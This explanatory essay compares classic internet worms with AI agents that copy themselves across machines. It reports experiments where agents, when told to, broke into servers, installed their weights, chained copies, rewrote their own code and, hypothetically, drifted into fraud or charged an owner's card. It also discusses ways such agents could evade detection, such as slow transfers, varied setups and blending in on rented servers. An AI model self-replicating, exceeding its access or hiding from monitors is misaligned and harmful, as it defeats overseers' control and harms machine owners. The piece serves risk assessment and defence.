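Address blocking has a sharp threshold at 20 minutes. With any longer reaction time, the worm eventually infects every vulnerable machine, and at two hours it does so within the day. Content filtering has no such threshold, because the worm spreads freely until the filters come on and then stops. Even a late filter therefore protects every machine the worm hasn't reached.

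Faster worms leave less time for both defenses. If a worm sends 100 probes per second, address blocking has to work within 3 minutes to limit infection to 10 percent of vulnerable machines, and content filtering has to work within 18 minutes. At 1,000 probes per second, content filtering has to work within 2 minutes.

The simulated Code Red, with the researchers' numbers, doubles every 14 minutes, against the 23 or 37 minutes that people measured for the real worm in 2001, so the 20-minute limit is probably too strict for Code Red itself. The table applies the same reasoning to the real outbreaks. Address blocking has to be faster than the time in the third column, and content filtering has to start everywhere before the time in the fourth.

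| Worm | Doubling time | Average time for one copy to find its next victim | Time until the worm has a tenth of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, as simulated | 14 minutes | 20 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| Code Red, as measured | 23 to 37 minutes | 33 to 53 minutes | 6 to 9 hours |
| Witty, starting from 110 machines | about 4 minutes | 6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds | just under 2 minutes |

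These figures are averages that assume steady growth, and a worm that happened to spread faster would leave less time. People could conceivably have filtered Code Red in time if they had agreed on what to do by midday. But a network engineer would have had less than two minutes to notice Slammer, understand it and get filters running across the whole Internet.

No real defense covers the whole Internet, so Moore and colleagues also tested partial ones. They placed 338,652 of the machines that Code Red had infected on a map of the Internet's 11,582 networks as of 19 July 2001, and assumed the filters took two hours to react. The worm still infected more than a quarter of the machines within a day when three-quarters of the networks filtered their own customers' traffic, but less than 5 percent when the 40 best-connected providers filtered everything that passed through them. Large providers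 also carry other networks' traffic, and the ten largest alone were on about 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines.

This makes coordination look more manageable, since 40 companies can agree more easily than thousands. But the result depends on the worm's speed. Filters at the top 100 providers could hold a worm to 1 percent only if each copy sent no more than about 30 probes per second, and each copy of Slammer sent more than a hundred times as many.

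Slowing a worm may be easier than stopping it. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact machines it hasn't contacted before. If every computer had this limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on most legitimate traffic. The worm would still grow exponentially, but defenders could have up to ten times as long to respond.

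### Were people too slow?

Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms have to detect an outbreak and react automatically within minutes. Slammer had just given them strong evidence for this. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) simulated a version of Slammer that knew every vulnerable address in advance, and it infected 95 percent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. Nobody has seen such a worm in practice, but it would spread too fast for a person to decide how to respond.

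The conclusion is right about what people can do once a fast worm is spreading, but server owners had six months to install a patch before Slammer appeared. Patched servers were immune however fast the worm spread, because Slammer had only one way in and couldn't use another. The same was true of Code Red, for which owners had at least three weeks to install the patch. In both cases people responded too slowly mainly because they started so late.

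Patching is a weaker defense against Witty, whose victims had about a day to install the patch. Shannon and Moore argued that relying on users to install patches isn't viable as a security model if even people who buy firewalls can't keep up. Patching is weaker still for devices like those Mirai infected, because many had no good way to receive patches.

The fast worms were also very easy to detect. Within minutes, Slammer's traffic had reached every network telescope in the world (systems that monitor unused internet addresses). All its copies sent the same message, so a single filter rule worked against all of them. Defenders can't count on having these advantages again, because they came from the way the worms spread. A program that contacted only machines already identified as vulnerable would never reach a telescope's unused addresses, and one that could find new ways in could keep spreading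 after the first weakness it exploited was patched.

A worm's scanning traffic helps defenders detect it only while the scanning continues. Researchers who studied Slammer considered what would have happened if the worm had stopped scanning after ten minutes and lain dormant on its 75,000 machines. They thought defenders would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

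## AI agents that spread by breaking into machines

An AI agent that spreads by breaking into machines repeats five steps. It finds a machine it can reach, gains control of it, moves the model's weights onto it, starts the model there, and leaves the new copy to look for machines of its own. The Slammer worm could reach a machine, take control of it, and start a new copy there with one 404-byte message. For an AI agent, moving the weights and starting the model are the cumbersome steps, and the time they take depends mostly on the hardware.

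A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, takes up 54 gigabytes. That is as much data as 134 million Slammer messages, and sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 72 minutes.

| Model | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
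| 27 billion parameters, 4 bits each | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters, about 8 bits each | 119 GB | 2 hours 39 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 744 billion parameters | over 1,000 GB | over 22 hours | over 2 hours |

If every copy has to send the model's weights to one machine at a time, the population can't double in less time than one transfer takes. This slows growth considerably on home connections, which often upload at well below 100 megabits per second, but only slightly in data centers. An agent can also avoid sending the weights by having the new machine download an open-weight model from a public site. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026 by the Berkeley AI safety group Palisade Research, describes an experiment in which agents did this in a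 minority of successful runs, although nobody had suggested it.

### Where the cycle breaks down

Researchers at Fudan University in China tested the last part of the cycle first. In December 2024 they gave two open-weight models, one from Meta with 70 billion parameters and one from Alibaba with 72 billion, scaffolding and an instruction to copy themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's model produced a working, separate copy in 50 percent of ten trials and Alibaba's in 90 percent. When something went wrong, the agents looked for the cause and sometimes shut down conflicting programs or restarted the computer to clear a hardware error. In 2025 the group reported a 70 percent success rate with a smaller model of 32 billion parameters. That agent had direct access to the target machine, so the test did not include breaking in.

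Palisade ran a test that included the break-in. Each run used two simulated machines, one with the agent on it and one running a web application with a planted weakness. The agent received a single instruction that named the target and no further human help. A run counted as a success if the model on the second machine answered requests. Several of the agents used open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and copied their own weights. Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT models run only on company servers, so agents using them installed the weights of a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters instead.

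| Model running the agent | Runs in which it gained full control | Runs that ended with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (27 billion parameters) | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion) | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (122 billion) | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

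Opus 4 took control of the target every time but left a working copy in only two of 36 runs. The improvement over the next nine months came in installing the copy. The smaller Qwen model also had trouble after breaking in, but at a later step. It gained control in 28 of 48 runs and moved the weights in 27 of those, but got the model running in only 16. The researchers trace most failures after the break-in to transfers that timed out or to agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Engineers can fix problems like these with better scaffolding, so success rates could rise even without better models.

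The break-in rates are the least informative numbers in the table, because each target had one easy weakness, no defenses to detect or block an intruder, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. According to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly." The installation rates probably carry over better to real attacks, because setting up a model on a machine one already controls is much the same job inside and outside a laboratory.

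The table also leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The 122-billion-parameter model refused 77 of 124 times. Counting refusals lowers the share of runs that left a working copy to 7 percent for that model and 27 percent for the 27-billion-parameter model. Refusals offer little protection with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the model not to refuse. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works."

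In all these experiments, people told the agents to replicate, so the results measure the agents' ability to replicate, not their inclination to do so. Palisade cites a December 2025 report in which Britain's AI Security Institute said it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. But a person who wanted to release such an agent could give it the instruction, and defenders would then face the same population of agents as if it had begun replicating unprompted.

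### From one copy to a population

Palisade also tested whether the copies could keep spreading by themselves. The team rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started the 27-billion-parameter model on the first with a single prompt. The agent broke into the second server, installed itself and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If the weights were stored at 16 bits per parameter, the connections must have averaged more than 130 megabits per second, even if the transfer had taken up each entire hop.

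A chain like this, in which each copy makes one more, isn't yet exponential growth. To estimate a doubling time, suppose that every copy keeps trying, that an attempt takes a time τ (tau), and that it succeeds with probability p. Each round then multiplies the population by 1 + p on average, which gives

doubling time = τ ln 2 / ln(1 + p)

If each attempt takes 54 minutes and always succeeds, the population doubles every 54 minutes. At a success rate of 33 percent, doubling takes about 2 hours and 10 minutes. In a separate series of tests with the 122-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 19 percent on the first hop to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third, where the targets had different weaknesses. At 6 percent, doubling takes almost 11 hours. The 81 percent rate for Opus 4.6 doesn't belong in this formula, because the copies it installed were Qwen models, which would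 then spread at Qwen's rate.

These doubling times are close to the fastest that present models could achieve, because the agents didn't have to search for machines to attack. The copies also needed servers with powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, and few servers on the public Internet have them. The Palisade researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that agents can reach and break into.

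*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published in June 2026 by a team led from the University of Toronto, describes an experiment that included some of the search. The agent started on one machine in an isolated network, knowing nothing about the 33 others. The others were servers, workstations and simulated household devices, with different operating systems and planted weaknesses. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model that fits on a single GPU. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each.

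On average, the agents correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and placed copies on 20.4. The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. About 88 percent of the machines that the agents controlled received a copy, so in this experiment the agents failed more often at breaking in than at installing copies.

Installation was easier partly because most copies didn't need a model of their own. When the agent reached a machine with a GPU, it installed the weights there. On weaker machines it installed only the scaffolding, which sent its requests to a copy of the model elsewhere. If one GPU machine became unavailable, the requests went to another. The team concludes that the worm had no single point of failure. That is true, but the copies on weaker machines couldn't plan anything without the GPU machines, which were fewer.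 At the start of each run, the model ran on machines outside the test network, which represented machines the worm had already taken over, so a new worm would have to find its first GPU some other way.

Growth from one copy to 20.4 in seven days is about 4.35 doublings, or one every 1.6 days. This average is crude, because growth probably slowed during the week as the agents ran out of machines. Mirai also spread much faster at first than its average doubling time of 75 minutes suggests. If the agents' spread followed a logistic curve with all 33 machines within reach, the early doubling time would have been about 1.2 days. Other features of the experiment sped up the spread. Every machine on the network had at least one usable weakness, whereas on a real network an agent would waste time on machines it couldn't enter. Nobody removed any copies during the week, and the machines had no software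 to detect or block an attack.

The Toronto agents multiplied far more slowly than Palisade's figures would suggest, probably mostly because of searching and failed break-ins. Their persistence made up for some of the failures. They kept notes on what they had tried, changed approach after repeated failure, and reserved targets so that two copies didn't work on the same machine. Several times, an agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. The researchers put their containment controls where the agent couldn't reach them because they had seen this happen.

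### Cheap devices and a very slow model

Anthropic's experiments, which Zhou and Freeman published on 12 October 2026, concern machines that most homes already have. In one test, the researchers used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with about 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. The model then produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 300-word reply would take about 17 minutes.

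An agent has to write a lot of text to set up a model on an unfamiliar device, because it reads error messages, reasons about them and tries again. Zhou and Freeman used the number of tokens this took in their tests and the speed of the TV boxes to estimate how long it would take to set up one new copy. They estimated 71 to 150 hours for Gemma and 28 to 51 hours for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On cheap devices, setting up the model is therefore by far the slowest step.

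By the same arithmetic, Gemma needs roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens per installation. A machine producing 50 tokens per second would generate them in 33 to 70 minutes, close to the 30 to 60 minutes that Palisade's agents took per copy. The tasks were not identical, but the comparison suggests that an agent on a TV box is slow mainly because the box generates tokens slowly. A faster chip in next year's model would be enough to shorten the doubling time.

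Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* repeats Anthropic's expectation that the number of copies might take days to double. The smaller model's setup times support this. If each attempt takes 28 to 51 hours and always works, the population doubles in 1.2 to 2.1 days. At first only 45 percent of the model's attempts succeeded, and at that rate doubling takes 2.2 to 4 days.

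The success rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent when each generation left notes for the next, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the research. At 84 percent, the population would double in 1.3 to 2.4 days. A population could therefore grow faster as it spreads, without any change to its weights. The window formula doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant growth rate.

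None of this includes the time needed to find a device and break into it, and Anthropic's test of the whole cycle deliberately made that part trivial. The researchers set up eight simulated Android devices on rented servers and left an entrance open on each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, went through all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was far too large for the devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a different model with 8 billion parameters on them. No other open-weight model completed the sequence by itself, even though the researchers let the smaller ones ask a larger model for help.

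Anthropic's evidence therefore shows that small models can set themselves up on cheap hardware and that a very large model can manage the whole sequence, but it doesn't yet show a small model managing the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would do so by the end of 2026, based on how quickly general ability had been rising. Canal would have said the summer of 2027. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model had already completed the cycle in May, but on servers with data-center GPUs and with the target's name in its instructions.

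### The Kimwolf estimate

To judge how large such a population might get, Zhou and Freeman looked at Kimwolf, a botnet made largely of cheap Android TV boxes. It included more than 1.8 million Android devices and briefly passed Google on a chart of the most popular websites, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Tom's Hardware reports a peak of over two million. Some of the boxes shipped with almost no protection, and many owners never learned that criminals were sending traffic through their boxes.

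If it takes 15 devices to run one copy of Gemma, two million devices can run about 133,000 copies. At the speed Anthropic measured, those copies would together produce about as much output as 40 H100s, a type of data-center GPU. Tom's Hardware points out that a few rack shelves of older equipment could do the same work. It calculates that even at 28 hours per device, infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of the agents' combined time.

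The comparison with 40 GPUs is a good argument against the idea that an agent could build a superhuman mind out of hacked televisions. The 6,300-year figure is less persuasive, because the copies would work at the same time. One copy would become two million in 21 doublings, which at 28 hours each take less than 25 days. The actual spread would take longer, since this calculation assumes that no attempt fails and that finding new devices takes no time, but when growth is exponential, the total hours of work are a poor guide to how long it takes. And even if the copies had little computing power between them, defenders would still have to clean up two million devices, in the homes of people who mostly don't know they own one.

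But a copy split across 15 devices can run only while all of them are working. Suppose each device has a 2 percent chance of dropping out on any given day, because somebody unplugs it or its connection fails. The chance that all 15 last the day is then only 74 percent. An agent could keep spare devices in reserve, but it would have to break into those too. Defenders could stop all the copies for a while by cleaning one device in 15, if each copy lost one and there were no spares.

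The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) adds that such a botnet would keep growing only if its devices infected enough others, and that it would spread more slowly than some conventional malware. Zhou and Freeman were unsure what form replication would take. They imagined a "digital slime mold" spreading slowly across badly protected devices, or a stronger model quickly breaking into data centers.

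### Size and secrecy

The size of an agent's weights may also give it away. O'Reilly compared sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. According to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic similarly argues that an AI worm has to choose between stealth and speed, because sending several gigabytes to each newly infected device leaves a visible trace, as does constant traffic between devices that share a model.

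An agent could make the transfer less conspicuous by slowing it down. Sending 54 gigabytes over a day takes only 5 megabits per second, about as much as a video stream. But each copy would then take at least a day to make, whereas Palisade's agents needed less than an hour. Monitoring therefore slows the spread of agents that have to avoid detection, even if it never catches a transfer.

How much monitoring helps depends on where the machines are. In a company whose staff never handle AI models, a 54-gigabyte transfer in the middle of the night ought to stand out. But Palisade's researchers point out that people move large models around every day on servers with GPUs, which are the most useful ones to an agent. Their agents also moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy a little differently, which makes it harder to write one rule that recognizes them all. On home networks, usually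 nobody is watching the traffic, although the Internet provider could. O'Reilly's objection is strongest for well-run companies and weakest for television boxes, which can run only small or very slow models.

### Why patching slows an adaptive agent less

Slammer exploited only one vulnerability, so patching it protected a server from the worm. The Toronto agent inspected each machine and then devised an attack for it, so patching one vulnerability removed only one of its several options.

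Patching slows a worm that depends on one weakness more than it slows an agent that can use several. Suppose the owners of 80 percent of machines have patched a particular weakness. A worm that depends on it can enter only the other 20 percent. Under the scanning formula, the growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so the worm takes five times as long to double as it would have without the patch. Now suppose each machine has three weaknesses, an agent can use any of them, and owners have patched each one on 80 percent of machines, independently of the others. Only 51 percent of machines have all three patches, so the agent can still enter 49 percent and takes only about twice as long to double as it would have without the patches.

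In practice, patches aren't independent, because an owner who installs one tends to install the others. The danger is therefore concentrated on neglected machines, while careful owners get nearly full protection. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, reported for Live Science that experts disagreed over how much alarm the Toronto experiment justified. The title goes too far as advice, because a machine with no usable weakness stays uninfected whether the attacker is a fixed program or an AI model, and patching still reduces the number of machines the attacker can reach. But a single patch can no longer halt the whole outbreak.

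Patching also depends on owners installing fixes before attackers can exploit the flaws, and the time they have to do so is shrinking. In the Toronto experiment, agents exploited three weaknesses disclosed after the model's training had ended, by reading the published descriptions. Real attackers have begun to do something similar. Google's report of November 2026 describes a system that worked out flaws from newly published fixes and then attacked websites whose owners hadn't yet installed them. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this suits AI because the system has to read only the old and new versions of a program and the maker's notes, whereas a search for an unknown flaw covers the entire program.

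The owners of the machines that Slammer infected had six months to install a patch. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign against a print-management program began in August 2026, four days after two flaws in the program became public, and hit hundreds of organizations. The attacker had probably used AI to prepare the attack and the list of targets. Gaining control of a victim's whole network took only minutes after the first entry.

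Defenders can't install a patch for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 such flaws under attack in August 2026, against an average of eight per month in 2025. One month is a small sample, and Google doesn't attribute the whole increase to AI. The same report contains some evidence that AI-written attacks are unreliable. After the makers of the programming language PHP released two patches on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on the patched flaws appeared online. They were probably written with AI and didn't work, but checking them still took up defenders' time.

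### What the critics dispute

In Geo News, Ciaran Martin objected to Anthropic's research on the grounds that running a small model on cheap televisions doesn't amount to a security crisis. That is a fair description of the test, and the rest of Anthropic's evidence doesn't change it much, because the only model that completed the sequence was too large for the devices it was spreading to. He also reasonably suspects a company with something to sell of exaggerating. Engadget noted that soon after the research appeared, Anthropic filed to go public.

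Groups other than Anthropic have also found evidence for replication. Palisade and the Toronto-led team, neither of which sells frontier models, each got an open-weight model that fits on one GPU to break into machines, install itself and continue from there. Palisade campaigns about the risks of AI, so it has reasons to want attention, but it published its code and the records of its runs for others to check. The Toronto team sensibly withheld its code and many details to avoid helping criminals, so outsiders can't yet confirm the most realistic of the results.

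Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the study of Mirai by Antonakakis and colleagues, makes a criticism that is harder to answer because he accepts that self-replicating models are coming. He told Engadget that Anthropic's simulated devices were trivially easy to break into, and that the model's spread wasn't "full propagation" because it split one copy of itself across several machines instead of putting a whole copy on each. He expects that most devices in a real AI botnet would run a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

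Palisade's chain across four servers is evidence against the claim about propagation, though not for household devices. Each copy had its own weights, scaffolding and instructions and needed nothing from the copy that made it. Bailey is probably right about cheap devices, and the Toronto worm already worked partly as he describes, with weak machines sending their requests to stronger ones. If he is right, doubling times based on setting up a model on each device are too long, because a small program installs in seconds. Such a botnet could grow faster than Anthropic's estimate, but it would depend on a smaller number of machines that run the model, which defenders could target first.

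Bailey also objects that adaptability isn't new. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to prepare a version for each. An AI model doing that work would be new, but he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it "in a compelling way." The Toronto results are stronger evidence that a model can do it. Their agent handled Linux, Windows and household devices without a version prepared for each, although the researchers had given it tools and a library of guidance for common situations. Human experts put a lot of work into that scaffolding once, and every copy of the agent could use it. This fits Bailey's prediction that AI will change the economics of attack and defense more than it will produce new kinds of attack.

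Bailey's argument about disguise seems less convincing. Some worms change their code and behavior to avoid recognition, and he says an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to do the same. But Palisade's copies already differed in how they moved and set up the weights, and the Toronto agent sometimes changed its own code, both without retraining. The weights did stay the same, though, so defenders might be able to search for a file of many gigabytes that is identical on every infected machine.

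No experiment has tested either critic's main practical point. Bailey expects well-secured devices to give even a misbehaving agent trouble, and O'Reilly thinks a medium level of monitoring would make Palisade's results look much less frightening. All three experiments used badly protected machines that nobody was defending. The measured doubling times, from a couple of hours to a few days, can therefore be used to estimate λ, the growth rate without interference, but not μ, the rate at which an alert defender would remove the copies.

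## AI agents that spread by renting or buying computing power

An agent that rents computers doesn't have to break into any, but it has to find work that pays for them, so how fast it spreads depends on how fast it makes money.

Suppose each copy earns r dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour to run, and has to keep T hours of costs paid in advance. Each copy then ties up cT dollars and adds r − c dollars an hour to the population's savings. If the copies spend all their savings on new copies, the growth rate is

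λ = (r − c)/(cT)

In an illustration with invented numbers, running a copy costs $20 an hour and the first 24 hours must be paid in advance, so starting a new copy takes $480. If each copy earns $25 an hour, it saves $5 an hour and needs 96 hours to fund another copy. A large population that pools its savings doubles sooner, in about 2.8 days, because new copies start saving as soon as they run. If each copy earns $21 an hour, 16 percent less, the population takes about 14 days to double, five times as long.

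Only the ratio of revenue to cost and the length of the prepayment matter, so the same formula applies to cheap and expensive servers.

| Revenue per dollar of cost | Doubling time with 1 hour prepaid | With 24 hours prepaid | With 1 week prepaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.05 | 14 hours | 14 days | 97 days |
| $1.25 | 2.8 hours | 2.8 days | 19 days |
| $2.00 | 42 minutes | 17 hours | 4.9 days |

The formula assumes that each copy is paid as it works. If clients take two weeks to pay, copies that earn $25 an hour double only about every 47 days, because each new copy runs up two weeks of bills before it receives any income.

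According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a population of agents that cover their own costs can last only if new copies come online faster than other people take copies down. In the illustration, a copy that earns $25 an hour can pay for a new one every four days, so copies have to survive for at least four days on average. At $21 an hour, they have to survive for at least 20 days. A hosting company that needs two weeks to find and close a suspicious account would be too slow to contain the agents earning $25 an hour, but fast enough to contain those earning $21.

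### What a machine costs

Nvidia's H100 is a common GPU for running large models. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), published by the rental marketplace Akash, puts most single-GPU rentals without a long contract at $2 to $7 an hour, with a market median near $3.39. At that median, the $20 in the illustration would rent about six H100s. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in Palisade's chain of servers, fits on one H100, so a copy would break even by earning $3.39 an hour if it had no other costs.

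Some companies ask for payment in advance. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks of eight H100s at $47.757 an hour, which comes to $1,146 a day.

The surplus is small compared with a copy's earnings and costs, so a modest rise in rents can wipe it out. One-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If the cost of a copy rose in the same proportion, from $20 an hour to about $27.65, a copy earning $25 would lose money and the population would shrink even if nobody removed any copies. SemiAnalysis also reported that rentals without a long contract had sold out for every type of GPU, so even an agent with plenty of money might have found nothing to rent that spring.

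Buying hardware is far too slow a way to grow. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for one card, not including the server. Suppose a copy of the agent running on a $30,000 card earns $4.24 an hour, which is 25 percent more than the median rent. Even if electricity and the server were free, the population would double only about every 200 days. The agent would also need somebody to receive and install the card.

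### Whether an agent can cover its costs

For Qu and colleagues, c includes not only rent but also the cost of running the model, paid tools, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. They concede that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long, and they cite the Remote Labor Index, on which the best agent at first completed 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard.

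The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 has since scored 16.1 percent on the index, about eight months after the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Opus 4.8 came second in the same round with 8.3 percent, and the previous leader, Opus 4.6, had scored 4.17 percent. The index contains 240 real projects, such as architectural designs and web applications, for which freelancers had been paid a combined $144,000. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, which the agent has to match or beat.

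The average project is worth $600, so an agent that succeeds at 16.1 percent of them earns about $97 per attempt. If the agent costs $20 an hour to run, it breaks even at just under five hours per attempt. At a 2.5 percent success rate, the limit would have been 45 minutes. This estimate is generous because it assumes that clients pay an unknown agent the full human price and keep hiring it even though it fails five times out of six. Fable 5 runs only on company servers, so a rogue agent using it would depend on a company's permission.

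Agents also waste money. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), who work for the company BlockRun, gave 12 models money to buy information, partly from simulated sellers and partly with real cryptocurrency. Nine of the models fell for a seller's trap at least once, usually a repeated charge or a price above the listed one. The researchers estimated that the models wasted between $21 and $71 of every $100, counting money spent on work that failed. At the lower rate, a copy has to spend $25.32 to get $20 worth of useful service, so the copy that earned $25 in the illustration would lose money again. Agents would probably waste less when renting a server at a posted price, but the margins are thin enough that a much smaller loss would still matter.

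The reported cases of agents trying to earn a living are hard to verify. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog articles and earned about $200 in a week, or about $1.19 an hour. That is slightly more than the cost of running MiniMax M2.5, a low-cost model, which its developer puts at a dollar an hour. A blog written in an AI agent's voice, *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, reports about two cents of income for every dollar spent. All five of its income sources had failed within 40 days. One site suspended the account, and a marketplace for agents rejected every bid.

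Even a profitable agent would earn less as its copies multiply, because they would compete for the same jobs. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent that bids below the market rate, wins more work, and passes the tactic on to its copies. That would help its own descendants at first, but also lower prices for every other copy. If all the jobs the agents could win were worth $1 million a day, the income would support at most about 2,100 copies that each cost $20 an hour to run.

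A rogue agent might earn more from crime than from freelancing. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to make money could drift into fraud because it earns more, even if its developer never intended that. An agent released deliberately could commit fraud from the start. Honest earnings are therefore a poor guide to the highest r that a rogue agent could reach.

Qu and colleagues accept that the economics are a real obstacle for now, but argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow trade, or only some of the time. This seems like a good argument that self-funding agents could exist, but a weaker one that they would multiply quickly, because the copies would soon saturate a narrow trade.

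### What RepliBench measured

Most tests of replication leave out the step of renting or buying computing power. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces its own replication benchmark, criticizes earlier experiments for giving too little weight to real constraints such as paying for computing power.

RepliBench, a test suite from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), includes tasks in which a model must buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the suite's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves. AISI stressed that the tasks were simplified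 and thought that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Agents have since become better at installing a working copy on another computer, which was their weak step. In Palisade's tests of May 2026, Opus 4.6 broke into the target and left a working copy there in 81 percent of runs. An agent that paid for its computing power wouldn't need to break in. Making money, supposedly the step agents were strong at, now looks like the harder one. An agent has to pass an identity check and place an order only once per account, but it has to make a profit every day, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that even the best models fail at most paid work.

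According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed autonomous replication in past versions of their safety frameworks as an ability that calls for safeguards. The companies' safeguards can limit what their own models do, but they can't restrict an agent running an open-weight model on a rented GPU.

### Agents that copy only their instructions and memory

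*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post, describes agents that run on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, and copy themselves without copying the underlying model. The text files that distinguish one agent from another contain its instructions and personality. They total about 50 kilobytes, roughly a millionth of the 54 gigabytes that Palisade's agents had to install. Uploading them along with the agent's history and to-do list should take about a second, and the framework is free to download.

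In the post's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server and goes to bed. The agent uses her login to create the server, installs the framework, copies its files over and starts the new instance. She remains in control throughout, but the agent would take the same steps if she had stopped paying attention.

The growth formula still applies to agents that copy themselves quickly, because every copy has to pay a model provider to use the model. Fast copying does, however, remove most of the setup time. Some hosting companies offer small servers for free, and a copy that pays for the model as it goes needs almost no money in advance. With an hour of costs prepaid and a 25 percent surplus, the population would double in 2.8 hours. An agent could also charge its costs to its owner's credit card, and would then need no income until the owner noticed the charges.

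A model provider has to tell these agents apart from legitimate ones before it can cut them off. The post suggests that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, but many ordinary applications do too. A blocked agent can also switch to another provider. It had few alternatives when the post appeared, because only the most capable models could run such agents for long. AISI put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so within a year an agent could probably do the same work on an open model that many companies host.

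A slow response might also make the agents harder to recognize. If copies alter their text files as they spread, the versions that survive blocking will become more common, even if no agent tries to evade it. The post therefore recommends acting before the agents have spread far. It still considers them much less dangerous than agents that carry their own weights, and more like computer viruses.

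### Renting compared with breaking in

| | Breaking into machines | Renting, with its own model | Renting, with a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits speed | Finding and entering machines, then setting up the model | Profit and prepayment | Profit and prepayment |
| Data per copy | Gigabytes | Gigabytes | About 50 kilobytes |
| Who might notice | Machine owners and Internet providers | Hosting and payment companies | Hosting and payment companies, and the model provider |
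| What limits the population | Machines it can enter that have enough power | Income and GPUs for rent | Income and the provider's consent |
| Who can stop many copies at once | Usually nobody | Each hosting company, on its own servers | The model provider |

Breaking into computers is probably faster than renting them at present. The experiments with break-ins point to doubling times of a couple of hours to a few days under easy conditions. Renting could match that in theory, but nobody has shown an agent that reliably earns 25 percent more than it spends.

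An agent that rents servers could take longer to detect than one that breaks into machines, but it should be quicker to remove. The victim of a break-in may notice a slow machine or strange traffic. The owner of a rented server is being paid for its use, and *Personality Self-Replicators* observes that an agent running on one looks much like any other web application. Once the agent is detected, the hosting company can switch off every machine on the account.

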